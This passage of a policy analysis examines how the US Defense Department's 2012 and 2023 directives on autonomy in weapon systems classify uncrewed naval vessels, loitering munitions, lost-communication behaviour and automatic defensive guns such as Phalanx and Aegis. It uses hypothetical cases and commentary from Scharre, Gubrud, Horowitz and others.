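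The Pentagon's classification was therefore defensible under the 2012 text, but nobody could confirm it from the missile's abilities alone. The definition of "specific target group" added in 2023 partly answers Gubrud's question, since a missile the Navy intends to send after a type of ship counts as autonomous. Outsiders still cannot check how crews plan to use a given missile.

### Case C: munitions that search for a type of ship

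An uncrewed vessel launches loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find something to strike. Their instructions are to search an area for any ship of a given type and attack it.

This system is autonomous because an officer chose the area, the type of target and the time of launch, but not the specific ship. CNAS (2016) described future fully autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. People would program and launch them, and the weapons would then select targets over a wide area using preset parameters.

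The Israeli Harpy selects which radar to attack. Its crew sends it to an area where they believe there are enemy radars, without knowing which one it will hit, and it dives into any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre contrasts it with a homing missile fired at a radar that a person has chosen. The two seekers may work identically, but the Harpy stays in the air longer and most likely has a wider field of view. For a loitering munition launched from a vessel, long flight time and a large search area also suggest that software will select the target.

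If each munition sends back an image and waits for an officer to approve the attack, the system becomes semi-autonomous. If each munition attacks unless the officer intervenes, the system is operator-supervised and so still autonomous. In the second part of his 2014 Just Security essay, Scharre doubted that weapons were trending toward choosing specific targets without a person, because militaries have strong operational reasons to want a communications link with future munitions.

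A program office should treat a munition built for long searches by ship type as autonomous, whatever a commander expects it to find on a given day. If only one ship of the given type is in the area, an officer could fairly argue that an order to attack "any" such ship selects that one, and that the type only helps the munition recognize it. This argument holds if the intelligence is current and the search is short. But another ship of the same type may arrive during a search that lasts hours, and the crew would have to rule that out for the whole area.

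### Vessels with both modes

Crews can switch some naval weapons between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The 2012 text did not expressly address such systems. The 2023 text lists systems "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" among the autonomous systems that require senior approval. It exempts semi-autonomous systems only if they have no mode intended to function autonomously. Scharre concludes that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review, and he cites the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense system as weapons with several modes. The directive's separate exemptions, including those for some defensive fire, may still apply.

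Suppose a remote magazine vessel normally waits for a destroyer's crew to choose each target but has a wartime setting in which its software chooses enemy ships. Under the 2023 directive, the vessel would count as autonomous from the start of formal development, even if the Navy promised to use the setting only rarely.

A vessel is harder to classify if it carries code that could select targets but that nobody intends to use. The directive refers to modes in which a system is "intended" to function autonomously, so dormant code alone probably does not change the class. A later software update could activate the code, and converting a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one requires a new review unless an exemption applies. The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to make programs document why a system is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding.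 A program office that relies on its intention not to use the code must therefore document that intention.

Tan's account of Anduril's Altius drones shows why a weapon's modes matter more than how it is usually operated. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator must approve each attack, and Tan concludes that the military reportedly runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If the Navy put such drones on a vessel, having an operator approve each attack would be enough for the semi-autonomous class only if the version it bought had no mode for attacking without approval, or if the Navy did not intend to use that mode.

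### The objection to the semi-autonomous class

Six days after the directive's release, Gubrud (2012) criticized it in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, writing that the policy "basically green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons against all targets, including people. He approved of one choice, to class a weapon as autonomous even when a person supervises it and can override it.

By 2015 Gubrud had concluded that the semi-autonomous class was too broad to be useful. A semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection. A crew can also select the target before the search begins, then send the weapon on what Gubrud calls a hunting mission. He asked whether an operator could select a target by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance or behavior, and whether the answers would become more permissive as technology improved.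 In 2023 the directive's drafters ruled out selection by type. They did not say whether an officer may select "the boats that fired on us this morning", a closed group that software might have to recognize by its behavior.

Gubrud's deeper objection is that recognizing a target is itself a decision. An anti-ship missile approaching an unknown ship compares radar and infrared signals with a database and computes a score. Weather, viewing angle and enemy countermeasures affect the signals. Engineers must let the missile attack at a score below complete certainty, or it would never hit anything. The missile's software therefore has to distinguish a warship from a passenger ship, whatever target an officer selected hours earlier. Gubrud cites his colleague Heather Roff, who called the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "a distinction without a difference".

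He instead proposed calling a system autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention, an approach he named "autonomy without mystery". A treaty could then list the existing weapons that states may keep. He would ban the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile outright.

Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office later rewrote it, answered that the definition should focus on the human's decision. According to Gubrud, they suggested rewording it to cover weapons intended to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged", and wanted to avoid the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. They also cited the Wren, a German Second World War torpedo that homed on propeller noise. If such an old weapon is autonomous, they argued, "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". In their 2015 paper, they argue that because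 concern about autonomous weapons is mostly about future ones, a definition that captures large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong".

Gubrud replied that the controversy was indeed about the future, and that the anti-ship missile gave a glimpse of it. He thought the suggested rewording changed little. He wrote that even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human only has to nominate the target.

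Gubrud is right that a seeker may perform the same calculation when attacking a flotilla as when searching for a type of ship, and Scharre accepts much the same point when he compares the Harpy with a homing missile. But the class also reflects what the officer knew. An officer who selects a flotilla knows roughly where it is and what is near it, and can judge before firing whether the attack is lawful, while one who selects a type of ship has judged only a description. This difference matters much less when a munition searches for hours than when a missile arrives within minutes.

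Gubrud and the Pentagon also wanted definitions for different purposes. Gubrud was designing a treaty, in which governments could negotiate exceptions for older weapons. The directive's definitions determine which weapons three senior officials must review. Under Gubrud's definition, those officials would have to review nearly every new homing missile unless the Pentagon wrote its own list of exceptions.

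### Inconsistent use of the terms

Tan complained in Just Security in July 2026 that companies, officials and commentators use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and that contractors choose whichever words help to win a contract. Descriptions of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, for example, conflict. Its maker, STM, states that a human operator performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

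Accounts of Russia's V2U drone also vary. Tan writes that it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS paper on redefining autonomy says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

Some of this variation comes from the directive, because the class depends on intended use. The same drone can be semi-autonomous in one navy and autonomous in another. A company's label is therefore weak evidence of a weapon's class, and buyers need to know the weapon's modes and the instructions crews will give it.

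Misunderstanding of the policy probably made matters worse. Horowitz wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that many people inside the Pentagon had believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Anyone who believed that had a reason to apply the semi-autonomous label too broadly.

Tan's example of the scattered tanks shows a gap in the definition. Two officers could agree on every fact about a dispersed flotilla and still disagree about whether a missile searching for the flotilla's ships is autonomous. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, the 2023 text already requires it to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Drafters of the pending revision could apply that requirement to target groups, so that a selection would lapse after a stated time or once the ships had scattered beyond a stated area. Once the selection lapsed, a missile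 with no link to an operator would have to break off its attack.

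## What happens when the link to the vessel is lost

An operator can choose targets for an uncrewed vessel only while the two are in contact. Jamming, distance or a broken antenna can cut the connection for hours, and a commander may order radio silence to keep an enemy from finding the vessel. The 2012 version of the directive had a rule about what a weapon could do while out of contact. The 2023 version omits it, so readers must now infer what is allowed from more general provisions.

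### The rule of 2012

The Department of Defense required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and engage any target or target group that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. It kept this requirement word for word in its 2017 amendment.

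The rule restricted only shooting, so a vessel that lost contact could still sail on, turn for home or stop. It also covered partial failures, such as when a vessel could send pictures to a destroyer but could no longer receive orders. Because the rule applied to weapons "integrated with" an uncrewed platform, the Navy could not avoid it by keeping the targeting computer on another ship.

The rule appeared in the paragraph that exempted semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, so it worked more as a condition of that exemption than as a ban. A vessel that would start choosing its own targets after losing its link could still go to sea if it passed the review.

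### What the 2023 version has instead

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 replaces the sentence on lost communications with a condition that a semi-autonomous weapon can be exempt from senior review only if it has no intended autonomous mode. A setting that lets a vessel choose targets after losing contact is such a mode.

The condition does not refer to communications, so it applies whether an officer, a timer or the loss of the link turns the setting on. It also covers crewed ships and aircraft, which the 2012 rule did not. Under the 2012 wording, a program office could have argued that radio silence by choice was not "degraded or lost" communications, but that argument no longer helps.

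A separate provision in the 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input". The 2012 text limited only the time and used "seek" instead of "obtain". A vessel that has lost its link can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain any, so the 2023 wording clearly requires it to end the engagement.

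The duty to end an engagement begins when the weapon cannot keep within its limits, which may be long after the link drops. If an officer allowed an hour for an attack and contact fails after ten minutes, the vessel may continue for the other fifty. If no attack is under way, there is no engagement to end, so this duty does not stop the vessel from starting one. The condition about autonomous modes has to prevent that.

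The glossary also lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, as the 2012 glossary did, and the Navy must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. A lost link is not necessarily a failure in itself, since a vessel that loses contact and holds its fire, as its designers planned, has arguably worked properly.

The general provisions are also less strict than the rule they replaced. In the 2023 text, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Scharre points out that testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon's behavior, whereas the 2012 text required them to "ensure" it.

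If the vessel uses AI, one of the department's ethical principles also requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. For a vessel out of contact, that ability would have to be on board, perhaps as a timer that shuts down the launcher.

### A remote magazine vessel loses contact

Suppose a remote magazine vessel is fifty miles from a destroyer. The destroyer's crew selects the vessel's targets and normally sends the command to fire. The Navy has fielded the vessel only as a semi-autonomous weapon.

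| When the link drops | Under the 2012 version | Under the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crew selects a target | The vessel must hold its fire | The vessel must hold its fire |
| After selection, before launch | It may fire at the selected target within the intended time | It may fire at the selected target within the intended time and area |
| After launch | The missile may continue to the selected target within the intended time | The missile may continue to the selected target within the intended time and area |

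If the crew has not selected a target, the vessel may keep tracking and classifying ships, and it can send the results to the crew when contact returns. It may not attack any of those ships, however hostile they look.

The period between selection and launch is more difficult. Both versions of the directive let software time the shot, so if an officer has chosen a frigate for attack, the vessel may be able to launch without hearing from the officer again. But an officer may also mark a contact to keep watching it while waiting for permission to fire. That mark does not select a target, so the vessel's software has to store it differently from a mark that does. This distinction was clearer in the 2012 definition, which used the word "determination". A program office might try to argue that the 2023 word, "identification", covers a contact that an officer had only marked.

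Even a valid target selection goes out of date. The vessel may have received the frigate's position from a drone or the destroyer, over the link that has now failed. After two hours, a frigate making 25 knots could be 50 nautical miles from its last known position. A missile fired at that position would have to search for its target, and the crew could no longer rely on the procedures that keep a missile of this type semi-autonomous. Under either version, a vessel without good sensors of its own should therefore hold its fire soon after losing contact.

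Neither version of the directive expressly requires that an officer be able to recall a stored launch order. If a targeted frigate surrenders, or a ferry comes alongside it, an officer who has lost the link cannot stop the launch. The law of war still requires feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a careful program office would make stored orders expire quickly.

After launch, the link to the vessel matters much less, unless it also carries updates to the missile. A missile that homes on the selected frigate is semi-autonomous with or without a connection. According to Tan, early versions of the Switchblade 600 could also keep pursuing a selected target after their data connection failed.

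The result changes if the frigate has already sunk and the missile's software picks another ship. A missile intended to choose a new target in this way is autonomous under both versions of the directive, so a lawyer would have gained little by arguing that the 2012 rule did not apply because the missile was no longer "onboard". The missile also still belonged to a system integrated with the vessel. If the Navy has approved it only as semi-autonomous, the missile has to end the attack, for example by diving into the sea.

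### Vessels that fight without a link

A weapon that can attack without a link is not necessarily autonomous. A fire-and-forget missile works without a connection, but a person has already chosen what it will hit. The United Nations report behind the dispute over the Kargu-2 drone described weapons in Libya that needed no data connection to attack, a capability it called "fire, forget and find", according to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian institute CEBRI. The added word "find" suggests an autonomous weapon.

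The same distinction applies to vessels. Suppose officers select a particular flotilla as the target before a missile vessel leaves port, and the vessel then sails in radio silence, finds the flotilla and fires. The vessel is semi-autonomous under both versions of the directive, as long as the flotilla is still a discrete group and the attack stays within the intended limits.

A vessel might normally wait for a destroyer's crew to select targets but, after thirty minutes without contact, attack any warship of a listed type within a set area. It is an autonomous weapon system under the 2023 version of the directive even if the link never fails, as is a vessel with a wartime setting for choosing targets. It needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

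That vessel would also have needed senior approval under the 2012 version. A program office might have called it semi-autonomous because it would attack only selected targets in normal operation, but this argument would have failed because the lost-communications rule specifically covered the vessel's behavior without a link.

The vessel would also be hard to classify as operator-supervised, because a stop command sent by radio cannot reach it once the link is lost. Designers could make the vessel cease fire whenever it loses contact, but then it could not fight without a link.

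Commanders cannot add such a mode on their own authority, even if they expect jamming. Both versions of the directive require them to ensure that no one uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior approval before that approval is given.

Demand for vessels that can fight out of contact is likely to grow. CSIS wants machines that can take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. Such a machine's class under the directive would depend on the goal. An officer who orders it to sink a particular frigate has selected the target, but an order to keep enemy warships out of a strait leaves the selection to software.

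### How drafters and commentators explain the deletion

Scharre's line-by-line commentary does not mention the deleted sentence. When he reaches the paragraph that used to contain it, he discusses only the new wording about autonomous modes. He said he would cover only the most significant changes, so he may have thought the deletion minor or may not have noticed it. More generally, he considers the essence of the review rules "largely unchanged" and thinks the drafters reworded them to make them clearer.

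Horowitz gave a similar account for the Pentagon. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he said that one aim was "clarifying the language" so that people inside and outside the department would understand it the same way. The CEBRI article quotes him as saying that every change answered at least one question about the original directive. If that is literally true, somebody had asked about the lost-communications rule, but the quotation doesn't include the question. The CEBRI article doesn't list the deletion among the main novelties.

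Human Rights Watch does not discuss the deletion either, but it asked about a related one. The 2012 text also required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 drafters cut that phrase. An unnamed official said they did so "for technical accuracy" and because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch objected that control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The objection has some merit when a link fails, because the attack still follows the officer's earlier judgment but the officer can no longer act to stop it.

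The same official said that the drafters had deliberately removed the words "manned" and "unmanned". That would explain why they revisited the sentence, which referred to "unmanned platforms", but not why they deleted it, because elsewhere they used other words, such as "remotely piloted or autonomous" vessels.

The most likely explanation is that the drafters considered the rule redundant. A weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact already met the definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the new condition about modes required senior review of it. The drafters also put that condition in the paragraph from which they removed the old rule. No official appears to have publicly confirmed this explanation.

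### Whether the result has changed

The deletion barely changes which vessels need senior approval. Under the 2012 version, the Navy needed approval for a vessel intended to choose targets after losing contact, and it generally still does. The new condition is broader in some respects, since it covers crewed platforms and deliberate radio silence.

The CEBRI article argues that "person", the 2023 glossary's word for an operator, could include a corporation, which might make its decisions through AI. That would make the change much more serious, because software aboard a vessel might then count as the operator and select targets after the link dropped, with the vessel still classed as semi-autonomous. This reading is weak, because the directive still requires human judgment over the use of force and, as the article itself acknowledges, US law gives AI no legal personality. Scharre takes "person"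 in its ordinary sense and jokingly dismisses the worry about "bots controlling bots".

The design requirements have changed more than the classification. The 2012 rule required engineers to build the weapon so that it would not choose new targets when communications failed. The 2023 condition depends on what the Navy intends. If a software fault made a vessel start selecting targets after losing contact, the vessel would have broken the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 version, the fault would not be an intended autonomous mode, and the Navy would have to show that it had reduced the risk of such a fault to an acceptable level.

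The 2023 text also drops the word "authorized." An enemy who jams the real link might send the vessel a false order to attack. The 2012 rule barred the vessel from attacking a target selected this way, because no authorized operator had chosen it. The 2023 text addresses this danger through requirements for cybersecurity and protection against tampering, which are more detailed but state the forbidden result less directly.

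The old sentence also let testers simply cut the link and see whether the vessel fired at anything an operator had not selected. They should probably run that test anyway, since the 2023 text requires realistic testing against enemy countermeasures, and jamming is an obvious one. But each program office now has to derive the test from general language, so standards might differ between offices.

Tan's proposals for the pending revision cover target groups and new uses of AI, not lost links. The drafters could restore the old safeguard by requiring that when communications fail, every semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform fire only at targets an authorized person has selected. The Navy could still build vessels that choose targets without a link, but it would have to submit them for approval as autonomous weapons.

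## Defensive weapons on and around uncrewed vessels

For decades, warships have carried weapons that choose their own targets, because some missiles arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Both versions of the directive exempt some of these weapons from senior review. The 2012 exemption covered only weapons defending ships and bases with people in them, and the 2023 version extended it to weapons defending uncrewed vessels.

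### The seconds available

Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the water, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they cross its horizon. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes missiles that descend to within a few meters of the surface and may go undetected until they are very close.

The distance to that horizon depends on the height of the antenna and the height of the missile. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) computes it, in kilometers, as

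√(2 × 6,371 × 4/3 × antenna height) + √(2 × 6,371 × 4/3 × missile height)

where 6,371 is the earth's radius, 4/3 allows for the way the atmosphere bends radar waves, and both heights are in kilometers. For an antenna 30 meters up and a missile at 5 meters, the result is 22.6 + 9.2, or 31.8 kilometers. An uncrewed vessel may have a shorter mast and so even less warning.

| Antenna height | Radar horizon | Time at 300 meters per second | Time at Mach 3 |
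|---|---|---|---|
| 30 meters | 31.8 km | 106 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 10 meters | 22.2 km | 74 seconds | 22 seconds |

Mach 3 is a realistic speed for an anti-ship missile's final approach. RANE's *United States The Supersonic Anti Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes the Russian SS-N-27 missile, whose final stage flies that fast about 20 feet above the sea and covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds.

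The crew has less time than the table shows, because the radar must confirm that it has found a missile and the defending weapon must hit the missile before it reaches the ship. Several missiles may also arrive together. An aircraft with radar can give earlier warning, but a vessel operating alone may not have one.

### Phalanx and Aegis in automatic mode

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that the Navy first installed in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires on missiles and fast aircraft by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The current version can also fire on helicopters, drones and small, fast boats. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that such weapons provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

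Aegis controls a ship's longer-range missiles. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes an automated system that works "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, such systems often have a fully automated mode for large salvos, in which an overwhelmed operator lets the computer pick targets and fire.

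Crews can choose how much to automate. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes another shipboard system that can either recommend when to fire or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam the attacker and launch decoys. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification, refers to "doctrine" that people enter into a combat system by hand, in advance, to select and adjust its automatic reactions.

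A rule such as "fire on anything approaching faster than a set speed" describes a type of target, so a gun that follows it is an autonomous weapon system even if a sailor is watching it. The Navy therefore needs senior approval or an exemption to develop and field such a weapon.

### What each version exempts

The 2012 directive exempted supervised autonomous weapons used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on manned installations, or on manned platforms if the weapons were onboard. Neither version of the directive defines these two kinds of attack. In ordinary usage, a time-critical attack leaves too little time for the normal decision process, and a saturation attack involves more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one.

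The 2023 version keeps that exemption and adds to it:

| Use of the weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a crewed ship from aboard that ship | Exempt | Exempt |
| Defending a crewed ship from another vessel | Senior review | Exempt |
| Defending a base with people in it | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is elsewhere |
| Defending an uncrewed vessel | Senior review | Exempt |
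| Jamming and other non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

Every exemption in the table except the one for jamming requires an operator who can stop the weapon, and none covers a weapon that selects people as targets. The exemptions for crewed ships and bases also keep the 2012 directive's limits, so they apply only to local defense against certain kinds of attack.

Under the 2012 version, an automatic gun that was exempt from senior approval on a destroyer needed that approval on an uncrewed ship, even though the gun worked the same way. Scharre writes that under the 2023 version, the Pentagon can put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval.

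Scharre interprets the older rule as requiring people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 drafters removed that safeguard for networked weapons. An uncrewed vessel moored off a naval base could now help defend the base under the same exemption.

The jamming exemption does not require a supervisor and is not limited to defense. A vessel that has lost contact with its operator could therefore keep jamming an incoming missile's radar under this exemption, even if it had to stop firing its gun.

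### How far "defending" reaches

The exemption for uncrewed vessels, paragraph 1.2.d(3) of the 2023 directive, covers supervised weapons used against materiel targets "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". It omits the phrase that limits the defense of crewed ships, so the defense need not be local, the weapon need not intercept an attack that has begun, and the attack need not be fast or large. Scharre calls the omission interesting but does not explain it.

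The directive's flow chart has the same difference. Its question about platforms and installations with people aboard mentions "time-critical or saturation attacks", but its question about uncrewed vessels does not. If the omission was an accident, it happened in two places.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as "defending" the machine that carries it. For example, he said, the Army could give a robot dog that carries supplies an automatic cannon for self-defense without senior approval, and the robot could then fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them.

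The broadest reading would let an uncrewed vessel enter a contested strait and attack every warship within 100 miles, since any of them might sink it. A lawyer could support this reading by pointing out that the drafters included limits in the preceding paragraph but not in this one.

But this reading would let the Navy avoid senior review of an offensive weapon merely by putting it on an uncrewed vessel and sending the vessel somewhere dangerous. The drafters also chose "defending" over a broader word such as "operating", so "defending" should exclude some uses.

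The better reading is that something must be attacking the vessel or about to attack it, but the attack may be slow and the weapon may respond at longer range. Covering slow attacks would be useful because an enemy could send a boat to tow away an empty ship, with nobody aboard to resist. That would hardly be a saturation attack and might not be time-critical. This reading is only an inference, and the directive does not specify how imminent the attack must be.

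The weapon can be on a different vessel from the one it defends. For example, a destroyer's gun could qualify while protecting a drone boat beside it. The defended vessel must be "operationally deployed", so the clause probably does not cover a ship laid up in its home port.

### Speedboats as "materiel targets"

The directive refers readers to the DoD Dictionary for the meaning of "materiel". Scharre describes the word as the military's term for equipment, not people. He considers "materiel targets" equivalent to the 2012 wording, which ruled out "selecting humans as targets". His examples of permissible targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside. Kallenborn pointed out that tanks do too, and saw "a lot of vagueness" in the rule.

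A speedboat with six people aboard is therefore probably a materiel target if the software recognizes it by its hull, speed and course, and selects and aims at the boat itself, even though the attack may kill everyone on board. The exemption would not cover a gun whose software aims at a man climbing over the rail or at survivors in the water.

Some software might classify a boat as hostile because a camera detects someone aboard holding a rocket launcher. The boat is arguably still the target, but a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the software had selected the person.

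On this reading of the limit, the Navy would need senior approval for an automatic weapon that shoots a single boarder but, oddly, not for one that sinks a crewed boat. The distinction makes more sense for incoming missiles, which carry nobody and are hard to mistake for anything else at sea. A fast boat may belong to fishermen, whom the law of war protects whether or not the weapon is exempt. Even if the weapon is exempt, the Navy must test it for the risk of mistaking a fishing boat for an attacker.

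Human Rights Watch wrote that an exception for weapons that target equipment "may be legitimate". It objected that the directive still permits autonomous weapons to target people after senior review, and that a waiver can remove that review. It quoted the clause on defending crewed places but did not discuss the new exemption for uncrewed vessels. It also called the exempt weapons semi-autonomous, though the clause covers supervised autonomous weapons.

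### A supervisor far from the gun

An operator must be able to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive sets no maximum distance or delay. Whether a remote supervisor is good enough therefore depends on how quickly the weapon can do harm.

Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, and 3,000 a minute, or 50 a second, at boats. A signal through a high-orbit satellite takes about half a second to reach an operator and return. Preparing the video, noticing a mistake and pressing the stop button could easily bring the total to five seconds, in which time the gun could fire 250 rounds at the wrong boat.

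A supervisor in that position can do little after the first shot. Supervision would work only if the operator could stop the gun before it fired, for example by watching the approaching boat for a minute and marking it as friendly. An operator would have little chance to do that against a missile that crosses the horizon 22 seconds away. Designers could help by letting operators block fire in certain directions or against certain kinds of object before any attack.

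The network may also fail, and an enemy planning an attack has good reason to jam it. Breaking Defense reported that under the 2023 rule a weapon "is still allowed to fire" when a remote supervisor has lost contact and nobody is on site. The directive does not state this. It allows the supervisor to be off site but still requires a design that lets them intervene.

The definition refers to what a weapon "is designed to provide", so a brief, unexpected outage probably does not change the weapon's class. But if the Navy expects jamming and builds the gun to keep firing through it, the claim that the gun is supervised is weak. A gun that held fire whenever the link dropped would leave the vessel defenseless, so the Navy might instead put the supervisor on a nearby ship with a short-range link that is harder to jam, or submit the gun for senior approval.

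### Case D: an automatic gun on an uncrewed vessel

The Navy mounts a Phalanx gun on an uncrewed vessel. The gun weighs 13,600 pounds, so the vessel has to be much larger than a Corsair, which can carry about 1,000 pounds. In automatic mode, the gun selects its targets while a sailor on a destroyer a few miles away watches and can stop it.

Under the 2012 version of the directive, the Navy needed senior approval for this gun because the vessel was not a manned platform. A gun that fired only at targets the sailor had chosen would have been semi-autonomous and so exempt from that approval, but the sailor might not have chosen targets quickly enough to stop a missile.

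Under the 2023 version, the gun is exempt when it defends the deployed vessel against missiles or drones, as long as the sailor can really intervene. It is probably also exempt when it defends against an attacking speedboat. The exemption does not cover firing on a patrol boat that is only passing by, because the gun would not be defending anything.

The exemption for the gun does not extend to the vessel's other weapons. If the vessel also carries anti-ship missiles, they need a separate justification, such as having a crew select every target. The directive lets a program rely on different exemptions for different uses, but a commander could not use the gun's automatic mode to clear a harbor of enemy boats without specific approval.

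The gun's magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at missiles. Sailors can reload it on a destroyer, but a vessel with nobody aboard must wait for a crew, so firing at a false alarm could leave the vessel undefended.

### Case E: interceptors that protect a destroyer

A remote magazine vessel carries interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down other missiles. When an enemy salvo approaches a destroyer, the destroyer's Aegis system selects which incoming missiles to shoot down and sends the vessel the command to launch.

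In automatic mode, this is an autonomous weapon system. The 2012 version of the directive required senior review of that mode because the exemption covered only "onboard defense" of manned platforms. The interceptors that provided the defense were on another ship, though a lawyer could have argued for the exemption because the controlling computer was onboard.

The 2023 version exempts "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel", which fits this case closely. The attack must still be time-critical or a saturation attack, and the defense must be "local". "Local" most likely refers to the area around the destroyer, not the launcher's position, because otherwise the clause could not cover a network of separate ships.

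Interceptor flight time may restrict the arrangement more tightly than the directive does. An interceptor averaging one kilometer per second needs about 80 seconds to travel 50 miles. If the destroyer's own radar detects a Mach 3 missile only 31 seconds before impact, the uncrewed vessel must be much closer or another sensor must give earlier warning.

Supervision is easier here than in Case D because the officer is on the ship where the software runs. If the link to the vessel fails before a launch, the vessel receives no command and does not fire on its own, though the destroyer may lose some of its protection.

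The exemption would not let Aegis automatically attack the ship that launched the salvo. Sinking that ship might prevent another salvo, but it would not "intercept" an attempted attack. This limit matters because Aegis can also fight ships and submarines.

Paragraph 1.2.d(3) does not mention interception, so a program office might try to avoid this limit by claiming that the interceptors protect the uncrewed vessel. The paragraph would cover an interceptor fired at a missile heading for the vessel, but it fits poorly with a system whose main purpose is to protect the destroyer's crew.

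The CSIS proposal would count targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. If the drafters adopted it without also revising the exemption for networked defense, it could be unclear whether the exemption covers both the Aegis software and the interceptors.

### A small temporary crew

Technicians may board an uncrewed vessel to repair an engine or take it through a busy harbor. Under the 2012 version of the directive, the vessel would have counted as a manned platform only while they were aboard, and an automatic gun could have qualified for the exemption during that time. The exemption depended on how the Navy intended to use the weapon, so planning to operate the gun without a crew was enough to require review.

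The 2023 version of the directive exempts the gun whether or not people are aboard, but under different clauses. When people are aboard, the clause on platforms "with onboard personnel" covers its use against fast or massed attacks. The looser clause on uncrewed vessels may also apply, because a ship that steers itself is arguably still "autonomous" even with three mechanics aboard. The directive does not specify which clause takes precedence.

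It would be odd to use a clause written for uncrewed machines to allow broader automatic fire while people are aboard. The Navy could avoid this by applying the stricter limits whenever anyone is on the ship. It should also not count the mechanics as supervisors just because they can reach a power switch. Supervision is an operator's job, and the directive requires the Navy to certify that operators have been trained on the weapon.

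### Official explanations and objections

Official accounts of the 2023 directive stressed continuity. Horowitz described the changes as "clarifications and refinements" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. The official news story *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the core of the directive had not changed.

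Outside the government, Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw no substantial changes. But the Navy once needed three senior officials to approve an automatic gun on an uncrewed ship, and now it usually does not. None of these accounts explains why the drafters made that change.

Critics focused on what the policy permits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the text seemed meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, since they would know which criteria to meet. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to stop these weapons from spreading.

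Drones have since increased the pressure to automate defenses. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a November 5 memo, officials are to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo was largely a response to drones over military bases, and nothing in the article suggests that it changes the directive's exemptions. But a drone swarm attacking a vessel fits those exemptions well, because the drones are uncrewed and may arrive in large numbers.

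The case for automatic fire is weaker on an uncrewed ship than on a crewed one. Breaking Defense noted that a weapon able to fire without its supervisor could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, or kill people if it fires by mistake. Such a weapon might save the destroyer's crew in Case E, but in Case D it protects only a hull and its cargo, and a mistake could kill people on a nearby boat or aircraft. The uncrewed vessel may still be worth defending this way, especially if other ships depend on its missiles, but the 2023 directive gives it the looser of the two exemptions.

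## When senior officials must approve the weapon

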